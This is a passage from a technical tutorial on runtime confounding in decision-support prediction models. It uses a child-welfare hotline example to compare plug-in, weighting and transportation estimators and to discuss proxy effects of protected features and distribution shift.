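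- the outcome, and how far ahead to predict it
- the predictors, which must be available at the moment of use and measured there in the same way.

The last requirement separates $V$ from $Z$. Luijken and colleagues point out that developers usually pick predictors because they are available at the bedside and predict well, without considering confounding, so the analysis may have to adjust for variables that are not in the model.

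The notation $E[Y^a \mid V=v]$ covers only part of this list. For instance, it does not specify the population. If staff looked at the score only when the call left them undecided, the relevant average would be over those undecided cases, and the average over all referrals with the same history could be quite different.

The duration of the intervention is also easy to overlook. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts, at the start of labour, the risk of serious harm to mother or child within 72 hours. "Vaginal delivery" could mean ruling out a caesarean for the whole of labour, or aiming for a vaginal delivery for the first hour and then following usual practice. The second version is closer to the decision people make, but it makes the target depend on past practice, so its predictions apply only to hospitals that make later decisions similarly. A third option is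 to state a rule in advance, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal, which allows for later events without relying on usual practice.

The hotline has the same ambiguity. Someone may report a screened-out family again a month later, and staff may investigate then. If the outcome is harm within a year, "screened out" most naturally means screened out today and handled as usual afterwards. Then $\nu$ depends on how staff respond to later calls, but not on how they made past decisions like today's.

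### Features withheld because they are protected

The target $\nu$ uses any information the runtime features carry about the withheld ones. This is desirable when the withheld feature is the call, because the county would use the call itself if its software allowed. But if the withheld feature is race and a rule forbids using it, the people who wrote the rule may also object to a model that infers race from an administrative history and adjusts the score accordingly.

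A developer can avoid this by changing the weights in the average:

$$
\nu(v) = \int \mu(v,z)\, p(z \mid V=v)\, dz, \qquad \bar\nu(v) = \int \mu(v,z)\, p(z)\, dz.
$$

The first average uses the mix of $Z$ among people with runtime features $v$. The second uses the mix in the whole population for every $v$, so it describes an artificial population in which the protected feature $Z$ is independent of the runtime features.

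To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that half of all families belong to group 1 and half to group 0, and that half of all families have many earlier referrals.

| | Few earlier referrals | Many earlier referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in group 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Risk in group 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share of families in group 1 | 20% | 80% |
| $\nu$, using the mix given $V$ | 0.12 | 0.38 |
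| $\bar\nu$, using the population mix | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Within each group, families with many earlier referrals have a risk 20 points higher than families with few. The gap is also 20 points under $\bar\nu$, but it is 26 points under $\nu$. The extra 6 points are a *proxy effect*. A family with many referrals gets a higher score under $\nu$ partly because it is more likely to belong to group 1.

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method for removing proxy effects and illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. The usual procedure is to include the protected feature when fitting the model, then replace each person's value with the population average when making predictions. In a linear model, this gives $\bar\nu$ exactly. Pope and Sydnor found that their method keeps more predictive accuracy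 than dropping every feature that correlates with race, though it still loses some. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same approach to profiling jobseekers as lowering both the model's predictive power and the risk of discrimination.

Accuracy is the main argument for $\nu$. Among families with many earlier referrals, the true average risk is 0.38, while $\bar\nu$ is 0.35. An agency that used $\bar\nu$ and investigated above 0.36 would investigate none of these families, four-fifths of whom belong to group 1. If investigation protects children, removing the proxy effect withdraws protection mostly from the group the rule was supposed to help, but if investigation is mainly a burden on families, the same result looks like a benefit. The choice between the averages depends partly on what a high score leads to, which can't be settled with statistics.

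The argument for $\bar\nu$ is that leaving race out of the inputs achieves little if other inputs stand in for it. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* makes this argument in legal terms and proposes two statistical methods for removing both direct and proxy effects of race. It argues that these methods uphold equal protection because they don't treat people differently based on group membership. In tests on New York City's pretrial system, it found that nearly all commonly used algorithms violate principles underlying the Equal Protection Clause by including variables that correlate with race.

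The case for $\bar\nu$ is stronger if the recorded outcome is suspect. If staff at the hotline offered services (the outcome that Coston and colleagues predict) more readily to families of one race in otherwise identical circumstances, $\mu$ will contain that difference, and predictions from $\nu$ will reflect it for anyone whose history resembles that group's. Averaging over the population spreads the difference evenly but doesn't correct the outcome data.

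Another argument for $\bar\nu$ comes from work on disparate learning processes that try to bring the rates of favourable decisions in different groups closer together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated a company that had always hired on experience alone, where women had less experience on average. The learning process narrowed the gap in hiring rates by using hair length to infer sex, so it rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired and favoured some long-haired men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a process meant to help women puts women in machine learning at a disadvantage because it favours applicants from subfields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction.

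Neither $\nu$ nor $\bar\nu$ requires equal rates across groups, so these criticisms don't apply directly. But $\nu$ can have a related fault. Suppose a family's neighbourhood predicts its race well but adds no information about risk once race is known. Under $\nu$, two families of the same race with the same history can get different scores only because they live in different neighbourhoods. Under $\bar\nu$ they get the same score, because neither $\mu$ nor the weights vary with neighbourhood.

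Lipton and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which the permitted features determine the protected one, so that $z = g(v)$ for some function $g$. Any model that uses $z$ can then be rewritten to use only $v$, and they argue that the rewritten model deserves as much legal suspicion as the original. In this case $\nu(v) = \mu(v, g(v))$, which is the prediction the developer would have made with race as an input.

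$\bar\nu$ also has a problem here, because it requires $\mu(v,z)$ for every combination of $v$ and $z$, including combinations that never occur. If every family with many earlier referrals belonged to group 1, there would be no data to support the 0.30 in the table, and the model would have to extrapolate. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, studied Pope and Sydnor's method in food-safety enforcement, where using consumer data to target inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. They found that the method may be limited when groups have very different values of the predictors, and that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse. So when the runtime features reveal more about race, the objection to $\nu$ is stronger, but there is also less data to support estimates of $\bar\nu$.

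Even where $\bar\nu$ works, it doesn't equalise scores between groups. In the invented example, the average score is 0.31 in group 1 and 0.19 in group 0. This 12-point gap, compared with about 16 points under $\nu$, remains because group 1 has more families with many earlier referrals. If those referrals reflect biased reporting, $\bar\nu$ leaves that bias in place. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, address such bias more directly. They compare white and Black defendants with the same underlying potential for misconduct, and count it as discrimination if the algorithm's inputs differ systematically between them.

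Both averages use race during training, which may itself be contentious. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports a consensus that blinding a model to race does not prevent discriminatory effects, but notes that scholars have begun to question whether designers may legally consider race.

At the hotline, the withheld features include both race $R$ and the call $C$, and a developer doesn't have to treat them alike. One option is to average over the call in the proportions that occur among families with the same history and race, and then average over race in the population's proportions:

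$$
\bar\nu(v) = \sum_r p(r)\, E\big[\mu(V,R,C) \mid V=v, R=r\big].
$$

This keeps the administrative history's information about the allegation and discards its information about race. Coston and colleagues target $\nu$ for both features, so their model's predictions can still reflect any information about race in a family's history.

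## How runtime confounding differs from distribution shift

Deployed models often go wrong because of *distribution shift*, meaning that the cases they are used on differ statistically from the cases they were trained on. Runtime confounding can be described as a kind of distribution shift, but the usual correction for the most familiar kind does nothing to remove the bias that runtime confounding causes.

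In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $p(v)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcome, $p(y \mid v)$, does not. For example, a hotline might start receiving more calls about families with long histories, while the risk for any given history stays the same. The usual correction weights each training case by the ratio of the new density to the old one at its value of $v$. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, note that if the old and new inputs cover the same range, covariate shift requires adaptation only when the model is misspecified, for instance because it is too simple to fit the true relationship.

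In *concept drift*, $p(y \mid v)$ itself changes. If the county's services improved, the same history might mean a lower risk than before. Weighting the old cases by their inputs can't correct for this, because their outcomes still follow the old $p(y \mid v)$.

### One population, two sets of features

Runtime confounding can occur without either kind of change between training and use. In the earlier example, 1,000 referrals had the same administrative history, and half had serious allegations. Suppose the same staff handle 1,000 more referrals just like them next year. A model trained in the usual way would still predict a 0.18 risk of harm for screening out, and the true risk would still be 0.30. The only change is in the set of features, because the records include the allegation and the model's inputs don't.

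Coston and colleagues say that the setting where a model is used differs from the training setting because some confounders are no longer accessible, not because of distributional shift. Barnatchez and colleagues, however, describe Coston and colleagues' 2020 paper as dealing with covariate shift across treatment levels. Both descriptions are right because they compare different groups. All past cases and all new cases can come from the same distribution, even though the past cases that *received decision $a$* are distributed differently.

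The idea that predicting outcomes under a decision involves covariate shift is older than the term runtime confounding. *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) already described it that way, and Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, built a method on it. In the notation used here, training ignorability and consistency give the cases that received $a$ the distribution

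$$p(v,z \mid A=a)\; p(Y^a=y \mid v,z),$$

while the distribution for all cases is

$$p(v,z)\; p(Y^a=y \mid v,z).$$

The second factor is the same in both, so given the full record this is a pure covariate shift. By Bayes' rule, the weight that corrects it is

$$\frac{p(v,z)}{p(v,z \mid A=a)} = \frac{P(A=a)}{\pi(v,z)},$$

which is the inverse of the propensity, times a constant.

When $Z$ is removed, the covariate shift in $(V,Z)$ becomes a change in the outcome relationship given $V$. As the derivation of the confounding bias showed, the cases that received $a$ have a different mix of $Z$ from all the cases with the same $v$. Under runtime confounding, this makes $p(Y^a=y \mid v, A=a)$ differ from $p(Y^a=y \mid v)$. The two are equal if the covariates include all the confounders, a condition stated in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022).

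A developer who notices that screened-out families differ from families in general might still try to correct for this with the features the model has. The weight would be $w(v) = p(v)/p(v \mid A=a)$. But all the cases with the same $v$ get the same weight, so it cancels out of their average:

$$\frac{E[w(V)\,Y \mid V=v, A=a]}{E[w(V) \mid V=v, A=a]} = E[Y \mid V=v, A=a] = \omega(v).$$

In the example, $V$ has only one value, so every weight is 1 and weighting leaves 0.18 unchanged. With more values of $V$, the weights could change which histories a simple model fits best, but the model would still be fitting $\omega$.

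Weights based on the full record do work. Staff screened out 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the serious ones, so each screened-out mild case counts 1.25 times and each screened-out serious case counts 5 times. The 400 mild cases then count as 500, and the 100 serious ones also count as 500. The 40 harmed children among the mild cases count as 50, and the 50 among the serious cases count as 250, so the estimated rate of harm is 300 in 1,000, or 0.30.

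Monitoring the model's inputs for distribution shift wouldn't catch the error either, because the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use.

### Missing features and privileged information

Several other problems involve a mismatch between training and use. The table compares what a developer can observe in each, where $V$ denotes the features available in use and $Z$ denotes any others. The last column shows whether fitting an ordinary model of the outcome on $V$ is enough.

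| Problem | Observed in training | Observed in use | Source of the error | Is it enough to refit on $V$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $V$, and $Y$ for every case | $V$ | The mix of $V$ changes | Yes, with a flexible model and overlapping inputs; otherwise reweight on $V$ |
| Features newly missing at deployment | $V$, $Z$, and $Y$ for every case | $V$ | The old model relies on $Z$ | Yes |
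| Learning with privileged information | $V$, $Z$, and $Y$ for every case | $V$ | Training data are limited | Yes, though it may take more data |
| Runtime confounding | $V$, $Z$, $A$, and $Y$ under the decision taken | $V$ | Past decisions depended on $Z$ | No, training must use $Z$ |
| Confounders never recorded | $V$, $A$, and $Y$ under the decision taken | $V$ | Past decisions depended on something outside the records | No, and there is no $Z$ to correct with |

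Runtime confounding most resembles distribution shift when features go missing at deployment. Zhou and colleagues study *missingness shift*, in which the pattern of missing values changes but the joint distribution of the underlying features and outcomes stays the same. In their motivating example, a regional healthcare provider's records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, presumably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded data would change even if patients' health did not.

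Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift is a form of covariate shift if the data show which values are missing and missingness depends only on fully observed features. They mainly study the harder case in which a missing value looks like a genuine zero, as when a vaccination goes unrecorded.

In one of their examples, a feature is always present in training and always missing in use. Two features are related by $X_2 = aX_1 + \text{noise}$, and the outcome is $Y = bX_1 + cX_2 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and both noise terms have variance 1. With $a=-3$, $b=3$ and $c=1$, if the missing $X_1$ is replaced with zero, the model trained on both features has a mean squared error of 10, five times the error from predicting the average outcome for everyone. The best model that uses only $X_2$ has a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 1, and an error of 1.9.

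The developer can find that model by deleting $X_1$ from the training data and refitting. This works because every training case has an outcome and no decision determined which outcomes were recorded. Under runtime confounding, the same steps amount to treatment-conditional regression, so a team that routinely retrains whenever an input disappears could introduce confounding.

Learning using privileged information also starts with extra features in the training data, but uses them to learn faster. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, compare the extra features to a teacher's explanations and comments, which a student has during lessons but not afterwards. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand. Records of past patients also describe complications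 during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks, and a learner could use these to find a better rule for new patients.

In the theory of Vapnik and Izmailov, error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when no available rule classifies all $n$ training examples correctly, but in proportion to $1/n$ when one does. By their estimate, the faster rate could reduce the number of examples needed from 100,000 to 320. A teacher who could tell the learner exactly how hard each example was would make the faster rate possible even when no rule classifies every example correctly. Real teachers can't do that, so the method estimates the difficulty from the privileged features.

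Vapnik and Izmailov state that learning with privileged information has exactly the same goal as ordinary learning, which is to find the best rule for predicting $y$ from the ordinary features, with all the data drawn from one distribution. If a developer applies the method to the families that staff screened out, the best rule is based on $\omega(v)$, and privileged information helps the developer reach 0.18 sooner.

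*Distillation*, a common way to use privileged information, shows where the confounding gets in. First a "teacher" model learns to predict the outcome from all the features. Then a "student" model learns to predict the teacher's outputs from the ordinary features alone. Suppose the teacher learns from the screened-out families and gets the outcome regression $\mu$ exactly right, so that it predicts 0.10 for mild cases and 0.50 for serious ones. If the student learns from the same families, it converges to

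$$E[\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v, A=a] = \omega(v) = 0.18.$$

If it learns from all 1,000 families, it converges to

$$E[\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v] = \nu(v) = 0.30.$$

The teacher is the same in both cases. What removes the confounding is applying it to families whose outcome under the decision nobody saw.

Some versions of distillation have this form, though they serve a different purpose. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, 2022) studies online shopping, where a click helps predict a purchase but hasn't happened yet when the site ranks its products. In one version, the teacher also predicts outcomes for cases that have none, and the student learns from both groups. If the cases without outcomes were the ones that received the other decision, this would estimate $\nu$, given training ignorability and positivity. But many distillation methods train the student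 on a blend of the teacher's outputs and the real outcomes, which in the example exist only for the screened-out families. With equal weight on each, the student would predict 0.26.

Privileged information also may not help with the problem it was meant to solve. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) repeated a simulation in which distillation had raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.95 with 200 training examples. With 2,000 examples, a model without privileged information also reached 0.95. In an image-recognition experiment, the advantage of using privileged information disappeared once they trained all the models for longer.

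They also tested two leading methods on four real datasets and found no benefit on any of them. They scored ranking on the shopping data from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A teacher model with access to clicks scored 73.2, its student scored 62.9, and a model trained without clicks scored 63.1.

Yang's results are more favourable to distillation, which beat several alternatives, including a model trained without it, on every dataset tested. But Yang also found that a very predictive privileged feature could make the student worse, because the teacher's outputs then varied so much that they were hard to learn from. Provodin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from the additional cases without outcomes. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say that the field still lacks a general account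 of when privileged information helps, and propose a way to measure how much it could help before training a full model.

These doubts don't apply to runtime confounding. When every case has an outcome, a model that ignores the extra features can, with enough data, predict as well as one trained with them, so it's unsurprising that the benefit of using them fades in large samples. Under runtime confounding, more data doesn't remove the confounding bias in a model that ignores them.

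### When the populations differ as well

A hospital that wants to use a model trained on another hospital's records has to deal with two shifts. One is between the treated patients and all patients at the hospital that supplied the records, and the other is between the two hospitals.

Let $S=1$ mark cases from the population that supplied the training data and $S=0$ mark cases from the population where the model will be used. The first group has full records and the second has only $V$. Barnatchez and colleagues keep the usual assumptions for the first group and add two:

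$$Y^a \perp S \mid V \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 < P(S=1 \mid V=v) < 1.$$

The first is that potential outcomes have the same distribution in both populations among cases with the same runtime features. The second is that the two populations overlap in $V$.

Zeng, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Generalization and Transportation*, had used similar assumptions to carry average treatment effects from one population to another that records fewer covariates. They applied the method to diet in pregnancy, taking estimates from an observational study to all pregnant women in the United States. Their formula for the average outcome in the new population has three steps:

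$$E[Y^a \mid S=0] = E\Big\{E\big[\mu(V,Z) \mid V, S=1\big] \,\Big|\, S=0\Big\}.$$

The inner function $\mu$ comes from cases in the first population that received $a$. Averaging it over all cases in that population with the same $v$ gives $\nu(v)$. The last step averages $\nu(v)$ over the values of $v$ in the new population.

#### When the assumptions are plausible

Barnatchez and colleagues think the first assumption will often hold when a single organisation collects full records for one batch of cases and only $V$ for the next, because the batch a case falls into usually depends on logistics and not on anything that affects the outcome. They note that Coston and colleagues make the same assumption implicitly.

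With two separate sites it is harder to judge, so Barnatchez and colleagues split the assumption into two conditions that together imply it:

$$Y^a \perp S \mid V,Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z \perp S \mid V.$$

They illustrate these conditions with stroke patients at two hospitals. The outcome is length of stay, and one possible treatment is thrombectomy, the removal of a clot. Both hospitals record age, blood pressure and a standard stroke score, but only the first measures blood flow in the brain. The first condition requires that patients who match on all these features, including blood flow, would stay equally long at either hospital under the same treatment. It could fail if one hospital had more staff and this affected length of stay. The second requires that patients with the same age, blood pressure and stroke score have similar blood flow at both hospitals. It could fail if, say, one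 hospital received the most difficult cases from the surrounding area.

When the second condition fails, the confounding problem recurs between populations instead of between decisions. If a county borrowed the hotline model and 70% of its referrals involved serious allegations, the model would still predict 0.30 when the correct prediction is 0.38. Weighting on $V$ can't fix this, for the same reason as before, and the county has no record of $Z$ to build better weights from. But it could read the allegations in a sample of its referrals and compare the proportions. The first condition is harder to check because it concerns outcomes that haven't yet occurred in the new population.

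Zeng and colleagues point out that to estimate a treatment *effect* in the new population, we need only assume that the average difference between the two potential outcomes, given $V$, is the same in both populations. If one hospital kept every patient a day longer than the other, whatever the treatment, predictions of length of stay would be off by a day, but the estimated effect would be right. They also show how to relax the assumption by limiting how far the populations may differ and deriving a range of possible values.

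Overlap is easier to check because both populations record $V$. Problems arise when the new population includes kinds of cases that never occur in the training population, since the model has no data on them. The training population can include extra kinds of cases without harm, and Zeng and colleagues require only that $P(S=1 \mid V)$ be above zero. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) discusses missing cases in clinical trials that exclude some patients for safety reasons, and describes restricting the new population to people who would have been eligible for the trial. The equivalent for a risk model is to give no score when $v$ lies outside the training data.

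#### The combined weight

The two shifts can also be corrected by weighting. Write $\kappa(v) = P(S=1 \mid V=v)$, and let $\pi$ be the propensity in the training population. Each training case that received $a$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{\pi(V,Z)} \times \frac{1-\kappa(V)}{\kappa(V)},$$

and all other cases get zero. The first factor makes the cases that received $a$ resemble everyone in the training population. The second is the odds that a case with these runtime features belongs to the new population, and it makes the training population resemble the new one.

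For an example that involves both, suppose the first county has 2,000 referrals. Half have the history from the earlier example. The other half have a lighter history with only mild allegations. Their risk of harm if screened out is 0.10, and staff screen out 80% of them. A second county has 1,000 referrals, 750 with the first history and 250 with the lighter one. The odds are therefore 750/1,000 for the first history and 250/1,000 for the lighter one.

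| Screened-out cases in the first county | Number | Harmed | $1/\pi$ | Odds | Combined weight | Weighted number | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history, mild allegation | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 375 | 37.5 |
| First history, serious allegation | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 375 | 187.5 |
| Lighter history, mild allegation | 800 | 80 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 250 | 25 |

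The weighted rate of harm is 0.25, which is the true risk if the second county screened out everyone. The raw rate among the screened-out families is 0.13. Matching them to the second county on history alone raises it only to 0.16, because the confounding remains. Using the propensity alone gives 0.20, which is correct for the first county but not for the second.

When the weights are used to compute an average, they have to be divided by their total, as in this calculation, because Barnatchez and colleagues' formula leaves out the constant $1/P(S=0)$. The omission makes no difference when the weights are used to fit a model, since multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which model fits best.

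A flexible model of $\nu(v)$ doesn't need the odds, because under the added assumptions $\nu(v)$ is the same in both populations. The odds matter for a simple model, which has to fit some histories better than others, and for any average over the new population, such as the model's average error. Another such average is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals, which Barnatchez and colleagues use the weight to estimate. The weight is a product of two factors, so it can get very large. A case of a kind that staff rarely screened out, with a history much more common in the new county than in the old one, may count as much as hundreds of others, and the result then depends heavily on what happened to a few families.

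## Training in two stages: outcome regression and weighting

A developer with full records can estimate the counterfactual target $\nu$ in two main ways. The plug-in method models the outcome using all the features and then averages over the withheld ones. Weighting fits the outcome on the runtime features alone, but counts some cases more than others to correct for how past decisions were made.

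### The plug-in method

Coston and colleagues describe the plug-in method as a simple way to avoid confounding bias:

1. Among the cases that received decision $a$, fit the outcome on $V$ and $Z$. This gives $\hat\mu(v,z)$, an estimate of the outcome regression.
2. Use $\hat\mu$ to predict the outcome under $a$ for every training case, including those that received the other decision.
3. Fit these predictions on $V$ alone, again using every case. The result is the deployed model, $\hat\nu(v)$.

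This is the same procedure as distillation with a student that learns from every family. In the example of 1,000 referrals, step 2 predicts 0.10 for half the families and 0.50 for the other half, so step 3 returns the correct 0.30.

The predictions from step 2 are *pseudo-outcomes*, values that stand in for each case's potential outcome in a second regression. Boyer mentions some alternatives for step 3. If $V$ takes only a few values, the developer can average the predictions for each value. The developer can also use $\hat\mu$ to simulate an outcome for each case, so that a family with a prediction of 0.50 gets a 0 or a 1 with equal chance. This adds noise, but the simulated outcomes are 0 or 1, like those in the original data, so an ordinary yes-or-no classifier will work.

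### Cross-fitting

A flexible model partly memorises its training cases. If a screened-out family came to harm through bad luck, $\hat\mu$ may overestimate that family's risk, and the second regression may then attribute the excess to the family's history.

*Cross-fitting* prevents this. The developer splits the data at random into two halves, fits $\hat\mu$ on one half, and runs steps 2 and 3 on the other. Then the halves swap roles, so that both stages use all the data, and the final prediction is the average of the two models' predictions. In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) explains that splitting makes it possible to bound the error without knowing which learning methods the developer will use at either stage.

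Each model still learns from only half the data, and the result depends somewhat on the random split. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, applied six related estimators of the effect of quitting on weight to data from 1,566 smokers. With a single split, the six estimates typically spanned 0.15 kg. Taking medians over repeated splits cut this to 0.07 kg. Both ranges are small next to the statistical uncertainty of about ±0.9 kg, but they concern an average over everyone. Predictions for particular kinds of people probably vary more.

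Coston and colleagues did not split the training data in their simulations. They thought developers may be reluctant to give up data, and they wanted to see how the methods perform outside the conditions their theory covers.

### How errors in the first stage carry over

With sample splitting, Coston and colleagues prove a bound on the plug-in method's error. It compares the method with an *oracle*, an imaginary second regression $\tilde\nu$ that has the true potential outcome $Y^a$ for every case:

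$$E\big[(\hat\nu(v)-\nu(v))^2\big] \;\lesssim\; E\big[(\tilde\nu(v)-\nu(v))^2\big] + E\big[(\hat\mu(V,Z)-\mu(V,Z))^2 \mid V=v\big].$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The oracle's error remains even with perfect outcome data, because the sample is finite. The plug-in method adds the full mean squared error of $\hat\mu$.

To see why, treat $\hat\mu$ as fixed, which splitting allows. The second regression then estimates the average of $\hat\mu$ given $V=v$, and this misses the target by

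$$\hat r(v) = E\big[\hat\mu(V,Z)-\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v\big].$$

Kennedy proves that the error of a regression on estimated outcomes is at most a constant times the oracle's error plus the expected value of $\hat r(v)^2$. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), so $\hat r(v)^2$ is at most the mean squared error of $\hat\mu$ among cases with $V=v$.

Kennedy's theorem requires the second regression to be stable in two ways. Adding a constant to every outcome must add the same constant to the predictions, and two outcomes with the same average given $V$ must lead to errors of similar size. Methods that average over nearby cases meet both conditions. Linear regression may not, but Coston and colleagues note that a weaker condition still gives a bound on the error averaged over $V$.

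They also point out that the plug-in method solves a harder problem than necessary, because it estimates $\mu$, which depends on every feature, while the target $\nu$ depends only on the runtime ones. By a standard result, the squared error in estimating a smooth function of $p$ features is about $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\beta$ measures smoothness. Suppose there are 4 runtime features and 16 withheld ones, and $\beta=2$ for both functions. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for a function of the runtime features and 0.22 for a function of all 20. Reducing the larger error to 0.01 would take a trillion cases.

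The bound can be too pessimistic, because errors in an outcome model may cancel when averaged, as Karim notes. If $\hat\mu$ gave 0.14 for mild cases and 0.46 for serious ones, both would be off by 0.04, but their average would still be 0.30.

A developer shouldn't count on this, however. When data are limited, models often pull their predictions towards the average of the cases they learned from, which is 0.18 for the screened-out families. If $\hat\mu$ goes halfway, it predicts 0.14 and 0.34, and the plug-in method returns 0.24. If $\hat\mu$ ignores the allegation altogether, the method returns 0.18, the same as treatment-conditional regression. So a first-stage model that makes too little use of $Z$ lets some of the confounding bias back in. (The doubly robust method adds a correction for such errors.)

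### Weighting by the inverse propensity

Boyer derives a second formula for the target:

$$\nu(v) = E\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}}{\pi(V,Z)}\,Y \;\middle|\; V=v\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}$ is 1 for cases that received $a$ and 0 for the rest. Among cases with the same full record, a share $\pi(v,z)$ received $a$. Counting each of them $1/\pi(v,z)$ times makes up for the others, so the average within that group is $\mu(v,z)$. Averaging over $z$ then gives $\nu(v)$.

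The developer estimates $\pi$ from the full records of all the cases, then fits the outcome on $V$ among the cases that received $a$, weighting each by $1/\hat\pi$. In the earlier example, these weights were 1.25 and 5 and gave the correct value of 0.30.

This matches the plug-in answer because the two methods are algebraically identical when both use simple proportions within each combination of $v$ and $z$. Their answers differ when there are too many combinations to do this and both methods have to rely on models. The plug-in method then depends on a good model of outcomes, and weighting on a good model of past decisions. In Karim's smoking data, the corresponding estimates of the average weight gain were 3.27 kg from an outcome model and 3.19 kg from weighting. For measuring a model's performance, Boyer suggests that weighting may be preferable when more is known about how people made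 the decisions, or when the outcome is very rare. The same reasoning applies to training.

Weighting is also convenient. Most statistical software accepts case weights, and Boyer notes that no separate step is needed to average over the withheld features. His own example is a model of heart-disease risk without statins, which he fitted as an ordinary logistic regression with *stabilised* weights. In the notation for a single decision, these are

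$$\frac{P(A=a \mid V)}{\pi(V,Z)}.$$

The numerator of the stabilised weights is the same for all cases with the same $v$, so it cancels out of their weighted average and leaves the target unchanged. It also makes the weights vary less between histories. But if the final model is too simple to fit every history well, stabilised weights make it fit best where $a$ was common in the past.

#### When propensities are small

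Suppose staff screened out only 1% of the serious cases instead of 20%. Only 5 of the 500 families would then be screened out, each with a weight of 100. If two of the five came to harm, the estimated risk for the whole group would be 0.25. One more harmed family would raise it to 0.35. According to *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026), propensities near zero can produce extreme weights even after stabilisation.

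A common remedy is to cap the weights. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias (*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, 2025). Karim's rule, which treats any propensity below 0.025 as 0.025, limits each weight to 40. With that cap, the estimate in this example would average about 0.21 instead of 0.30, because the serious cases would count for too little.

*Overlap weighting* avoids extreme weights by weighting each case by the probability of the opposite decision, which can't exceed 1. This method suits some questions about treatment effects, but it changes the mix of withheld features among cases with the same $v$, so it doesn't estimate $\nu$. In this example, serious cases would make up 6% of the weighted total instead of half, and the estimate would average about 0.12.

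The plug-in method is also short of data, since its prediction for serious cases would rest on the same five families or on an assumption that families with other histories are similar. The result may look more stable than a weighted estimate, but only because the model is extrapolating. Karim therefore recommends examining the estimated propensities before choosing an estimator, since no estimator can replace the missing comparison cases.

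Weighting can also lose its effect in a neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weights had a large effect early in training, but that after enough training most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. This may be because a large network can eventually fit every training case, which leaves no errors for the weights to act on. The same could happen at the hotline, where hundreds of administrative features make nearly every family's history unique. In the paper's experiments, a penalty on large coefficients restored part of the effect, but how much the weights matter then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

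### Filling in the withheld features at prediction time

Another idea is to fill in a guess for $Z$ at prediction time. Whether this helps depends on which model uses the guess. As noted earlier, it does not help treatment-conditional regression.

Imputing the missing features more accurately doesn't help much either. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, prove that a sufficiently powerful model, given enough training data, makes the best possible predictions with almost any imputation method. If the training data contain only cases that received $a$, the best possible prediction is $\omega(v)$. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) reports tests on 19 datasets in which more accurate imputation brought only minor gains when the prediction model was powerful.

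Putting a guess for $Z$ into the outcome regression $\mu$ is more promising, because $\mu$ has no confounding bias. The obvious guess is the average of $Z$ given $V$, but this gives the right answer in general only if $\mu$ is linear in $z$. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) give a counterexample in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. Suppose the missing feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average outcome is its square. The correct prediction is the average of the square, 1/3, but inserting the feature's average, 1/2, gives 1/4.

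Le Morvan and colleagues show that the size of this error depends on how sharply the function curves and how much the missing feature varies once the others are known. With one missing feature and constant curvature, the error is half the curvature times that variance. In the counterexample this is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac1{12}$, which is the gap between 1/3 and 1/4.

The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no feature. A logistic regression could reproduce the hotline example's risks of 0.10 and 0.50 exactly. But if the developer enters 0.5 for the allegation, halfway between mild and serious, the model returns 0.25 instead of 0.30.

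The correct procedure draws many values of $z$ from $p(z \mid v)$, computes $\mu(v,z)$ for each, and averages the results. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best prediction when the chance that a feature is missing depends only on features that are always present. In the hotline example, half the draws would be mild and half serious, so the average would be 0.30. The draws have to come from a model of all the families, because only a fifth of allegations are serious among screened-out families, and draws from a model of those families would give 0.18 again.

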